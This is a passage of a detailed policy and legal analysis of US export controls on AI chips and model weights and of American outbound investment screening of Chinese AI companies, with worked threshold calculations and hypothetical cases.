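BIS also restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers, which could affect universities. KPMG (2022) quotes the definition, which covers systems with at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a hall 20 metres square with a 3-metre ceiling. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. A university in Shanghai would have needed a little over 10,000 A800s to reach either figure, so the definition affected national computing centres much more than ordinary campus clusters.

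### The October 2023 rule

A year later BIS dropped the test for links between chips. Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS did so because chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. The new definition used both TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density test, a designer could split one fast chip into several small ones, each below the TPP limit, and sell them in a single package.

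The entry now has two paragraphs. The first covers the fastest chips, with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. The second covers chips that miss the first but have either:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt from both paragraphs unless their TPP reaches 4,800. BIS meant to spare ordinary consumer products, but the rules still covered the RTX 4090, Nvidia's best graphics card for video games at the time.

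| Chip | Trillion operations a second (16-bit) | TPP | Density | Link speed (GB a second) | Meets the 2022 definition? | Meets the 2023 definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |
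| RTX 4090 | 330.3 | 5,285 | 8.7 | None | No | Yes |
| RTX 4090D | 294.2 | 4,707 | 7.7 | None | No | No |

Nvidia could have kept selling the RTX 4090 in China by notifying BIS under a new licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing. Instead it released the RTX 4090D, which has 11 per cent fewer processing cores and a TPP 93 points below the limit. The RTX 4090D is dense enough to meet the first paragraph, and only the consumer exemption excludes it. The exemption depends on what the seller designed and marketed the card for, so it still applies if a buyer puts hundreds of the cards in a server room.

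Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese data centres, where the exemption does not apply. The chip's TPP is 32 points too low to meet the first test in the second paragraph, and its density is too low to meet the second.

The 2023 rule also covered more buyers. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to other countries on its lists of security concerns, such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. Officials would normally approve those applications but refuse ones from companies based in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The requirement also covered those companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese retailer's office in Frankfurt needed a licence for chips that a German competitor could buy without one.

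BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rule. One warned that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and that other companies would either break it unknowingly or "over-comply" by stopping lawful sales. BIS rejected the claim that only specialists could understand the rule, but it simplified the calculation. When asked for more time before such rules take effect, BIS gave its usual answer that a delay would allow stockpiling.

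Exporters were still unsure in 2026 whether sales to foreign subsidiaries needed a licence. On 31 May BIS issued guidance that they did, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains. Some may have thought otherwise because BIS had stopped enforcing a later rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. BIS also said that "bona fide operators" of data centres could keep using chips they already had until further notice. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, notes that BIS did not define the term.

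### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the letter also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip reads stored data, and it matters especially when a trained model answers questions. The H20's memory was faster than the H100's, but the published definition did not measure memory speed, so officials used the letter to add a new test.

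Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the government assured the company that it would grant licences, and in August officials said they expected 15 per cent of the revenue in return.

In January 2026 BIS replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales of much faster chips to buyers in China and Macau. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 6.7 times that of the H20, which BIS had needed a special letter to restrict nine months earlier. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limit with existing products in mind.

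Applicants have to meet several conditions:

- They must show that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- Sales of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. If Nvidia ships 100,000 H200s in the United States, it can send at most 50,000.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each batch in the United States.
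- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list any remote users from eight countries, including China and Russia.

The change applied only to buyers located in China and Macau. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to licences for a Chinese company's data centre in Singapore, although it may approve the same H200s for the company's data centre in Shanghai. That makes little sense if the aim is to keep computing power from the company, since American inspectors could probably visit Singapore more easily. BIS may have wanted to stop Chinese companies from buying abroad to avoid the sales cap and the testing, both of which depend on shipment from the United States.

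### Renting chips abroad

All these rules depended on who received the chips, so a Chinese company could avoid them by renting time on chips that somebody else owned in another country. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company, built data centres in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

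BIS responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to an organisation based in Macau or Country Group D:5, or to one whose ultimate parent is based there. Officials will decide these licence applications case by case.

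BIS did not declare that renting out computing power is itself an export, which would have contradicted its 2009 and 2014 opinions on cloud computing. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows those opinions without entirely overturning them. The licence requirement still applies to moving or transferring chips. On this wording, a data centre in Virginia can probably still rent capacity to a Chinese company, because nobody exports its chips.

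"A large amount" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. That is about 758 H100s at 15,824 TPP each, or about 95 servers with eight chips each. It would take about 2,400 A100s, so as chips become faster, fewer are needed to reach the threshold.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have a combined TPP of 32.4 million, in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly eight weeks. A customer just below the threshold, with 758 H800s used equally efficiently, would need about five months. The threshold therefore slows a training run of that size but does not prevent it, and frontier developers now use far more computing power than V3 needed.

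An operator cannot avoid the control by dividing a customer's chips among linked data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold also applies to the combined computing power of data centres that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator rents a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Norway and 400 in Portugal, each site supplies 6.3 million TPP. If the sites are linked, the control applies because their total is 12.7 million.

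A customer could still rent 700 chips from each of five unrelated operators. It could not easily train one large model on all of them, but it could run experiments or serve users. BIS's introduction refers to "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another, so a cautious operator would also add up what all its Chinese customers rent.

Under the EAR, a "transfer" includes a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country, even if the item stays where it is. If a Norwegian operator buys 1,000 H100s to serve local hospitals and two years later rents them to a Chinese company, it then needs an American licence, even if it has never dealt with an American exporter.

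Operators that supplied this much computing power to such customers before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals of this kind contestable. According to Wiley, American export controls did not previously bar such rentals.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to five more countries, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud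 company can therefore equip a data centre in Kuala Lumpur without a licence, while a Malaysian university needs one even for a small cluster of H100s that only its own staff will use.

**Chip factories.** *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a BIS rule, added checks for factories that make chips for other companies and for companies that package chips. Morrison Foerster explains that both must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data centre chips unless they can show otherwise, a presumption the factories already faced. The November rule leaves fewer ways to show this when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. A Malaysian start-up that designs an advanced chip for medical scanners may now find it harder to get the chip made.

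### Foreign-made chips under American law

American export controls can cover Taiwanese-made chips in a Norwegian data centre because of the foreign direct product rule, which extends the EAR to certain goods made abroad with American technology or software, or in a factory whose main equipment was made with such technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the rule matters far more for chips than for most products.

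Miller & Chevalier describe how a rule that BIS introduced in 2020 caught Bosch, the German engineering company. Two German subsidiaries made sensors and car software with equipment that was itself a direct product of American technology. Because Bosch knew that Huawei or its affiliates would use the products, it needed American licences to supply them, even though they were made in Germany. In June 2026 BIS fined Bosch about $36 million and noted that the company's small American compliance team had lacked the expertise to deal with the rule when it was introduced.

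The November rule goes further for data centres by removing the minimum share of American content needed to bring a product under the EAR. Suppose a Mexican factory builds a computer cabinet in which American AI chips account for 10 per cent of the value. For most destinations, the usual 25 per cent allowance would keep the cabinet outside the EAR. Under the new rule, anyone who knows the cabinet will serve a restricted data centre cannot rely on that allowance. Morrison Foerster says the rule applies to knowledge at any point in the supply chain.

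### One cluster for videos and chatbots

The data centre control does not apply to "commercial recommender systems". BIS gives those used by online retailers and social media companies as examples and says they do not pose the same threat. This exempts a large, mostly harmless use of AI chips, but the exclusion is hard to apply when a company uses the same chips for several purposes.

Suppose a Chinese video app company rents 1,500 H100s in Norway, with a combined TPP of 23.7 million, to choose which video each viewer sees next. This is a recommender system, so the operator needs no licence. A year later the company starts training a chatbot on the same chips.

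If the exclusion covered social media companies themselves, the chatbot would be exempt too, and any Chinese technology company with a video app could train language models without limit. BIS's reference to "these functions" suggests that it meant to exclude the activity, not the company. In that case, only the chips used for the chatbot should count toward the threshold. If the company sets aside 700 chips for it, their total is 11.1 million TPP, which is below the threshold. With 800 chips, the total is 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence.

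Few companies divide a cluster so neatly. The company in this example might instead use all 1,500 chips for recommendations by day and for the chatbot between midnight and 6 a.m. TPP measures how fast chips can work and doesn't account for how long they run. The company has 23.7 million TPP for its language model during those six hours, nearly twice the threshold, but 5.9 million averaged over the whole day. The peak figure fits the definition of TPP better, but using it would make even a brief nightly test count as much as continuous training.

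The company might also build a single model for both jobs. Some recommenders now use the same kind of neural network as chatbots, and a model that reads captions and comments to choose videos could also learn to write such text. BIS could address this with a rule based on a system's main purpose, but officials would then have to judge how a company uses its software.

The operator has the hardest task, because it must get the licence but often doesn't see what runs on the machines it rents out. BIS expects "robust due diligence" on customers. A cautious operator could ask the customer to keep its recommender on separate machines, or refuse to rent to Chinese companies. Anyone who wants a clearer exclusion can send BIS comments until 19 January 2027.

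### Companies owned by listed companies

BIS has also broadened its controls on particular buyers. It used to apply the Entity List only to the organisations and addresses it named, so a listed company could sometimes buy through a subsidiary with another name. In September 2025 the Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly. The listed parties were those on the Entity List, those on a separate list of military end users, and some people and companies under Treasury sanctions.

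BIS copied this method from OFAC's sanctions rules. Kharon, a company that sells data on business ownership, explains that listed owners' stakes add up, so a laboratory is covered if three listed companies each own 20 per cent of it. OFAC's method also covers a factory if a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of the factory, although the listed company's share of the factory is only 25 per cent. If the stakes counted this way total less than 50 per cent, no restriction applies automatically, but BIS treats a significant minority stake as a warning sign that calls for further checks.

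Exporters therefore had to investigate many more buyers. The restrictions on some listed companies cover even EAR99 items, so a software seller might have to trace a customer's owners before a routine sale. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) says that no commercial screening tool can add up ownership across the lists, and that European privacy law and Chinese law may forbid companies to obtain ownership data.

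The rule applied for only about six weeks. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) explains that the United States suspended it from November 2025 in exchange for China's suspension of export controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. In *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), BIS prolonged the suspension through 10 January 2027, after which the rule will return unless BIS acts again. BIS said it had not considered the public comments on the rule before extending the suspension, and would do so in later rulemaking.

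### The evidence for and against broad controls

Nvidia's redesigned chips are the best evidence in favor of broad definitions. Each time BIS published exact limits, Nvidia lawfully designed a product that fell just outside them, and some were nearly as useful as the restricted chips. DeepSeek trained a strong model on H800s, which the 2022 definition allowed. A broader definition might not have stopped DeepSeek, which might have found other chips or trained more slowly.

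Renting computing power is a similar case. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had exploited export control loopholes for years. Megaspeed's business supports his claim about remote access, since it sold Chinese companies computing power from chips they could not lawfully buy. US officials also suspect Megaspeed of passing chips on, according to Stan. That would be smuggling, which earlier rules already prohibited, so stopping it takes inspectors more than new definitions.

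The Cadence case also suggests that enforcement matters. Miller & Chevalier report that Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, sold to a Chinese customer that was an alias of a listed military university. BIS said that Cadence had reason to know this. Cadence pleaded guilty and faced $140 million in combined penalties and forfeitures under rules that predated the Affiliates Rule. A broader ownership rule would help more where the exporter doesn't know who controls its customer, but ownership is also hardest to trace in those cases.

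Evidence about the costs is scarcer because companies rarely announce sales they have decided not to make. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that the 2022 rule would leave a gap for foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones. BIS said it shared the concern about controls that only the United States imposes. The foreign direct product rule partly addresses this concern by covering factories in other countries, but it also gives those countries a reason to develop equipment without American technology.

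The government's reversals also make it harder to believe that each restriction was as urgent as BIS claimed when it skipped public comment. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025, then agreed to license it, and later moved to allow exports of the much faster H200. It also suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade deal. Officials can have good reasons to trade one security measure for another, and access to rare earths is a security interest too.

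Officials disagreed about the November rule as well. BIS said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. According to TechSpot, Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted publishing the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of blocking action on Megaspeed for months.

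The chip category began as two tests aimed at a few Nvidia products and grew into controls on speed, density, ownership and remote use, with officials using letters to fill gaps. The category first captured chip makers selling to China, then sellers of gaming cards and Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and now foreign data centres and universities in five more countries. Without a court order, officials narrowed it through the consumer exemption, the recommender exclusion and easier licensing for some fast chips, and suspended the Affiliates Rule.

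## AI model weights and the exclusion for open models

BIS's chip controls make it harder for China to train powerful AI models but do not stop anyone from sending China an already trained model. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS tried to fill that gap with the AI Diffusion Rule, which added a list entry for model weights. The entry deliberately left out open-weight models, which anyone can download. BIS never enforced the entry and deleted it in November 2026.

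### What the entry covered

A neural network turns its input into an answer through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers that determine how much each part of the calculation counts. Training adjusts them little by little until the output is useful.

The rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), singled out weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Developers often publish a network's design, and outsiders can sometimes work it out, but producing the weights of a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with, for example, a chemical weapon.

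The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations and included a formula for counting those operations. In a simple network with N weights, each piece of training data takes 2N operations to pass forward through the network and another 4N to work out how to adjust the weights. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6ND operations, so a network with a trillion weights reaches 10^26 after about 17 trillion pieces of data.

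Developers also had to count some of the computing that went into their training data. Suppose a start-up trained a small private model with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold, and used a fifth of them to train on unpublished answers from another company's closed model. Because that share is above 10 per cent, the start-up would have had to add the operations that produced the answers and those that trained the other model. If the other model took 2 × 10^26 operations, the small one would have fallen under the entry too. The rule made sense as a response to distillation, but the start-up would rarely have known how much computing the other company had used.

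BIS required a licence to send these weights to any country, and normally refused applications except those for 18 places it considered low-risk, such as Canada, Japan and Germany. A licence exception covered companies with headquarters there, if they met security conditions. BIS also exempted foreign staff of companies from the United States or those 18 places, and put no new limits on using a model through a website or a programming interface. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 restricted both.

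### Models made abroad

A new version of the foreign direct product rule extended the entry to weights produced outside the United States on advanced chips that the EAR covered. Suppose a French company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on H100s in Lyon and kept the weights private. It could have copied them to its own office in India under the licence exception, but selling a copy to an Indian company would have required an American licence, which BIS would normally have refused.

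BIS also worried about foreign customers training models in American data centres. In a warning added to its compliance guidance and reproduced in ETO AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, it told cloud providers to be careful when helping certain foreign-owned companies train a model covered by the entry.

### Two exclusions

The first exclusion was for weights that their developer had published, which mostly restated the existing published exclusion.

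The second exclusion covered closed models that were no better than what the public could already download. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a weaker model. To apply it, a developer had to find the most capable published model, as measured by widely used benchmarks, and estimate how many operations it would take to match that model using the most efficient published methods. A closed model trained with fewer operations than that was exempt. Developers could rely on official guidance, where it existed, or ask BIS to classify their model.

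The controlled set would therefore shrink as open models improved. If somebody published a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to match, closed models between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 would no longer be controlled. The developer of the open model could be in any country, so a Chinese laboratory could have released American companies' models from the control by publishing a good enough model. The threshold could only rise, because BIS specified that it should not fall when training methods became more efficient.

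BIS meant the exclusion to exempt closed models that were less capable than the best open one, but the test compared training operations rather than capability. BIS itself said that closed developers had proprietary methods that produced more capable models with the same amount of computing. A company with such methods might train a model with 2.5 × 10^26 operations that was clearly better than the open model in the example above, and that model would still be exempt.

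### A fine-tuned model

Many companies download an open model and train it further for their own purposes, which is called fine-tuning. A company that keeps the result private holds unpublished weights derived from published ones. The entry exempted such weights unless the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the operations needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher.

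Suppose the best open model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, and nobody could match it with fewer. A quarter of that is 2 × 10^25, so the fixed figure of 2.5 × 10^25 applies. A Chicago company that fine-tunes the model would have faced these results:

| Extra training (operations) | Total (operations) | What the company does with the weights | Covered by the entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 8.1 × 10^25 | Keeps them private | No, the total is below 10^26 |
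| 2.2 × 10^25 | 1.02 × 10^26 | Keeps them private | No, the extra training is within the allowance |
| 3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Keeps them private | Yes |
| 3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Publishes them | No |

The second row shows a drafting error. In its introduction to the rule, BIS gave the allowance as 2 × 10^25, which would have made that model subject to export controls. The text of the entry is binding and the introduction is not, so a company that read only the introduction would have applied for a licence it did not need.

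Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of the original computing, so the allowance was generous. The third company could also have waited until somebody published a model that took the same 2 × 10^26 operations. The second exclusion would then have exempted the company's private weights.

### Why BIS left open weights alone

BIS gave reasons for exempting open weights beyond the published exclusion. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its experts thought the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups used them to study AI safety and defences against cyberattacks, governments could test them directly, and small companies had built many of the leading translation programs on them. BIS promised to keep watching the risks.

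The obvious objection to the exclusion is that it leaves the most easily copied models uncontrolled. BIS had justified the control on closed weights by warning that a terrorist group could gain permanent use of a model by stealing its weights once, and that nobody could easily stop the weights from spreading afterwards. The same group could simply download open weights, and their safeguards are no harder to remove than those of a stolen closed model.

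BIS's best answer was that open models were weaker than closed ones, which may not remain true. In July 2026, *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a summary of an Axios report, described Chinese developers, many of whom publish their weights, as closing the gap with leading American companies. BIS's argument about the benefits of open models would still apply if the gap closed, but those benefits would have to outweigh larger risks.

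A control on open models might also have achieved little. Just Security argued that such controls would be porous and could damage American innovation and influence, and preferred to assess each model's risks and choose a form of release to match. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls work only at certain chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A government can act on the model itself only until publication, and American officials have little power over a laboratory that publishes from Beijing.

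### Two dates for one rescission

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to start complying with the Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. Kessler, the head of BIS, told officials not to enforce it.

The press release did not remove the rule, because an agency cannot remove a regulation with one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, later recorded Commerce's explanation that it had only begun the process of rescinding the rule, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. Many accounts nevertheless treat the announcement as the end of the rule. *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, an alert from the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent that month, refers to "the rescission" as if it had already happened, and the title of Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion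 Rule and Issues New Guidance* gives the same impression.

The GAO reviewed the announcement because Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked in November 2025 whether it was a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO decided that the planned rescission was not yet final enough to review, but that the instruction not to enforce was a rule, which Commerce had not submitted to Congress.

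BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The rule was meant to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule and replace them with a simpler framework.

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips, and said it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster confirms that the rescission removed ECCN 4E091. Two parts of the old rule survive, a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, but neither applies to weights.

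For 22 months the regulations required a licence for the weights of leading models, but no official enforced the requirement, even when Lutnick restricted Anthropic's two models by letter.

### Attempts to reach open models by other routes

In January 2025, days after a DeepSeek model had alarmed American investors, Republican Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much blunter approach than BIS's in the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill would have banned imports of AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, banned exports of AI technology to China, and restricted American research with a range of Chinese institutions. Anyone who wilfully violated the trade bans could have faced up to 20 years in prison.

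The bill set no compute threshold, so it applied to models regardless of their size or danger. An American student who downloaded DeepSeek's weights would arguably have imported Chinese technology. A volunteer who posted a small speech-recognition model online would arguably have exported it to China, by the same reasoning that officials once applied to encryption code. A professor could have faced penalties for writing a paper with a colleague in Shanghai. Congress has not passed the bill.

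The next push came in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of using restricted chips and distilling American models, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes growing use of Chinese open models abroad as another worry in Washington.

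Officials had already considered several measures in 2025. A Chinese summary of the Axios report, 凤凰网科技's *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型* (2026), lists four:

- putting several Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List
- security warnings from the National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office
- an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' safety and accepted liability for security incidents
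- a Commerce Department rule restricting Chinese open models under powers to protect supply chains

The government adopted none of them, because some officials feared that they would hold back innovation. Several of those officials had since left.

Putting a laboratory on the Entity List restricts what people supply to it, so if BIS listed Moonshot, Americans could still download Kimi K3. Both summaries instead suggest that a listing would stop Americans from getting a laboratory's technology without a licence. The Entity List would therefore have done less than its supporters may have expected. The supply-chain powers are a better fit because they apply to foreign technology that Americans use.

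Enforcement would be hard under any of these powers. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) notes that an outright ban on downloadable weights would be nearly impossible to enforce. Officials could more easily police the companies that host models, and a liability rule would probably have made many of them drop Chinese ones. David Sacks warned that leading closed laboratories were trying to use the government to remove their open competitors. Sacks has long opposed heavy AI regulation, but those laboratories do have a commercial interest in such restrictions. Small businesses would also lose a cheap option with few mature American substitutes.

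Restrictions on American models also help open ones. Lawfare reports that the day after Lutnick's letter, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised it as a model that any company anywhere could run on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026), by mid-October BIS had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou describes a narrower response of procurement bans, support for American open models, and technical defences by companies. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing conversation histories in ways that helped them extract its models' reasoning.

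### What a developer may do now

Suppose two programmers in Denver train a language model and want to publish its weights. No list entry covers model weights as such, whatever computing the programmers used. Once they post the weights where anyone can download and share them, the weights fall under the exclusion for published material and are not subject to the EAR. If they give the weights only to approved applicants, or forbid recipients to share them, they probably have not published them, even if they call the model open.

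Before release, the weights are subject to the EAR. The programmers can ordinarily send them to a tester in Kenya without a licence, but embargoes, the Entity List and the end-use rules still apply. BIS could also send the programmers a letter like the one Anthropic received, and its legal case would be stronger, since a tester who receives weights receives the model itself. Nobody has tested whether such a letter could stop them from publishing the weights. An attempt to do so would raise the prior restraint question that Bernstein's case left without a binding answer.

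They may also download Kimi K3 and fine-tune it, because the EAR regulate exports, not what Americans receive. If they keep the fine-tuned weights private, they can ordinarily send them abroad on the same terms as weights they trained themselves, without calculating an allowance. If they want to sell the fine-tuned model to the government, procurement bans matter. If they run it on a server for foreign customers, BIS's old cloud opinions suggest that they need no licence, though the June 2026 letter makes that less certain.

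The weights category began as a single compute threshold and grew, within the same rule, to cover models made abroad and models trained on other models' outputs. It would have applied to a few developers of the largest closed models and some companies that trained on those models' outputs, but officials dropped it two days before anyone had to comply. BIS had exempted published weights from the start, and open-weight developers have so far faced proposals but no rules.

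## AI as a category in investment screening

BIS could define model weights mostly by a numerical threshold because it only had to decide which files needed a licence. Investment law deals with companies, and a company might train models, sell software that contains one, or use a chatbot to answer e-mail. The American and British governments had to decide which of these activities make a company sensitive. The American government relied on computing power and a list of uses, while the British government chose three purposes, which it now plans to drop.

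### The American rule on investment in China

President Biden's order of August 2023 on outbound investment named three sectors: semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information technologies, and AI. The Treasury proposed detailed rules in June 2024 and finished them that October, according to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). Officials worried more about things like the management advice, contacts and hiring help that come with American investment than about the money, since China has plenty of money.

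The U.S. Treasury's *§ 850.202* (2024) begins its definition of an AI system much as Congress did in 2020, with a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. Congress left it unclear whether the rest of its definition was a requirement or a description of typical AI. The Treasury made it a requirement by introducing its own version with "i.e." A system must therefore use data to perceive an environment, turn what it perceives into a model "through automated or algorithmic statistical analysis", and use that model to reach a classification, prediction, recommendation or decision. A metal-strip thermostat does not qualify because it has no model. A program of hand-written rules probably does not qualify either, because no statistical analysis produced it.

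The second half of the definition removes most of that precision because, like Biden's 2023 order on AI, it adds any software, hardware or tool that operates "in whole or in part" using such a system.

If the Treasury had restricted investment in everyone who develops an "AI system", Americans could hardly have invested in a Chinese software company at all. The tests in the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* therefore do the real work. An American may not invest in a Chinese company that develops an AI system if any of these is true:

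- The company designed the system exclusively for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, or intends it for one of those uses.
- Training took more than 10^25 operations.
- Training took more than 10^24 operations and used mainly biological sequence data.

If none of these applies, the investor may go ahead but must notify the Treasury in any of three cases:

- The company designed the system so that it can serve military, intelligence or mass surveillance purposes, among others.
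- The company intends it for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots.
- Training took more than 10^23 operations.

The investor files a notification within 30 days after the deal closes to tell the Treasury who is funding what, not to request permission.

The two military tests differ only slightly. Suppose a California fund wants to invest in a company in Xi'an that sells traffic departments software for spotting vehicles in drone footage. If the company also plans to sell the software to the army, the investment is illegal. If the company designed it so that an army could use it, but has no such plans, the fund only has to report the deal. The outcome depends on the company's plans, which the fund can't easily check and which a start-up looking for money has an incentive to describe as civilian.

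### Three Chinese companies

First, suppose a start-up in Hangzhou trains a customer-service chatbot on 100 H100s rented abroad. Chips run well below their advertised speed in training. At a third of that speed, one H100 performs about 1.2 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 100 of them pass 10^23 operations in five weeks. At $2 an hour per chip, the run costs about $170,000. Any American who then buys shares in the start-up has to notify the Treasury, even though the chatbot's most sensitive task is tracking parcels.

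The computing threshold for the ban is much higher, at 10^25 operations. To pass it, the start-up would need 1,000 H100s for nearly a year. By the same arithmetic, the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model come to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The threshold alone would therefore not have barred an American from investing in DeepSeek when it released V3, the base of the model that alarmed American investors in January 2025.

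The start-up's plans for a model can matter more than the amount of computing used to train it. If it trains a model with a hundredth as many operations and sells it as a tool for testing customers' websites for security holes, its investors have to file a notice. They can't invest at all if the customer is a military intelligence service.

The second company, in Wuhan, designs enzymes for washing powder. It trains a model on protein sequences with 2 × 10^24 operations, and Americans may not invest in it. The Treasury set a lower limit for models trained on biological data because they might help someone design a pathogen or toxin, and the limit applies whatever the company makes. If the company had trained the model mostly on chemistry papers, with some protein sequences added, the ordinary limit of 10^25 would apply and its investors would only have to report the deal, even though the model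 might be just as good at designing proteins.

The third company, in Chengdu, downloads an open-weight model that somebody else trained with 2 × 10^25 operations. It trains the model further, with 10^21 operations, to read chest X-rays, and sells the result to hospitals. The rule's definition of "develop" includes substantive modification, so the company is probably developing an AI system. It is harder to decide how much computing to count, because the test covers a system "trained using" more than a given amount without specifying who must have done the training. If the original training counts, the investment is illegal. If only the company's own training counts, it used a hundredth of the amount that requires even a notice.

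If the original training counts, a restaurant-booking app that calls on the same model could be an AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations, because the definition covers any application that runs partly on AI. The Treasury almost certainly did not mean to ban investment in such apps. But if the original training never counts, a company could take the best open model, add a modest amount of training and raise American money freely. BIS faced the same choice with model weights and wrote an explicit allowance for fine-tuning. An investor in the Chengdu company has no such allowance to rely on, and a cautious one would ask the company how many operations went into the original training and how many into its own.

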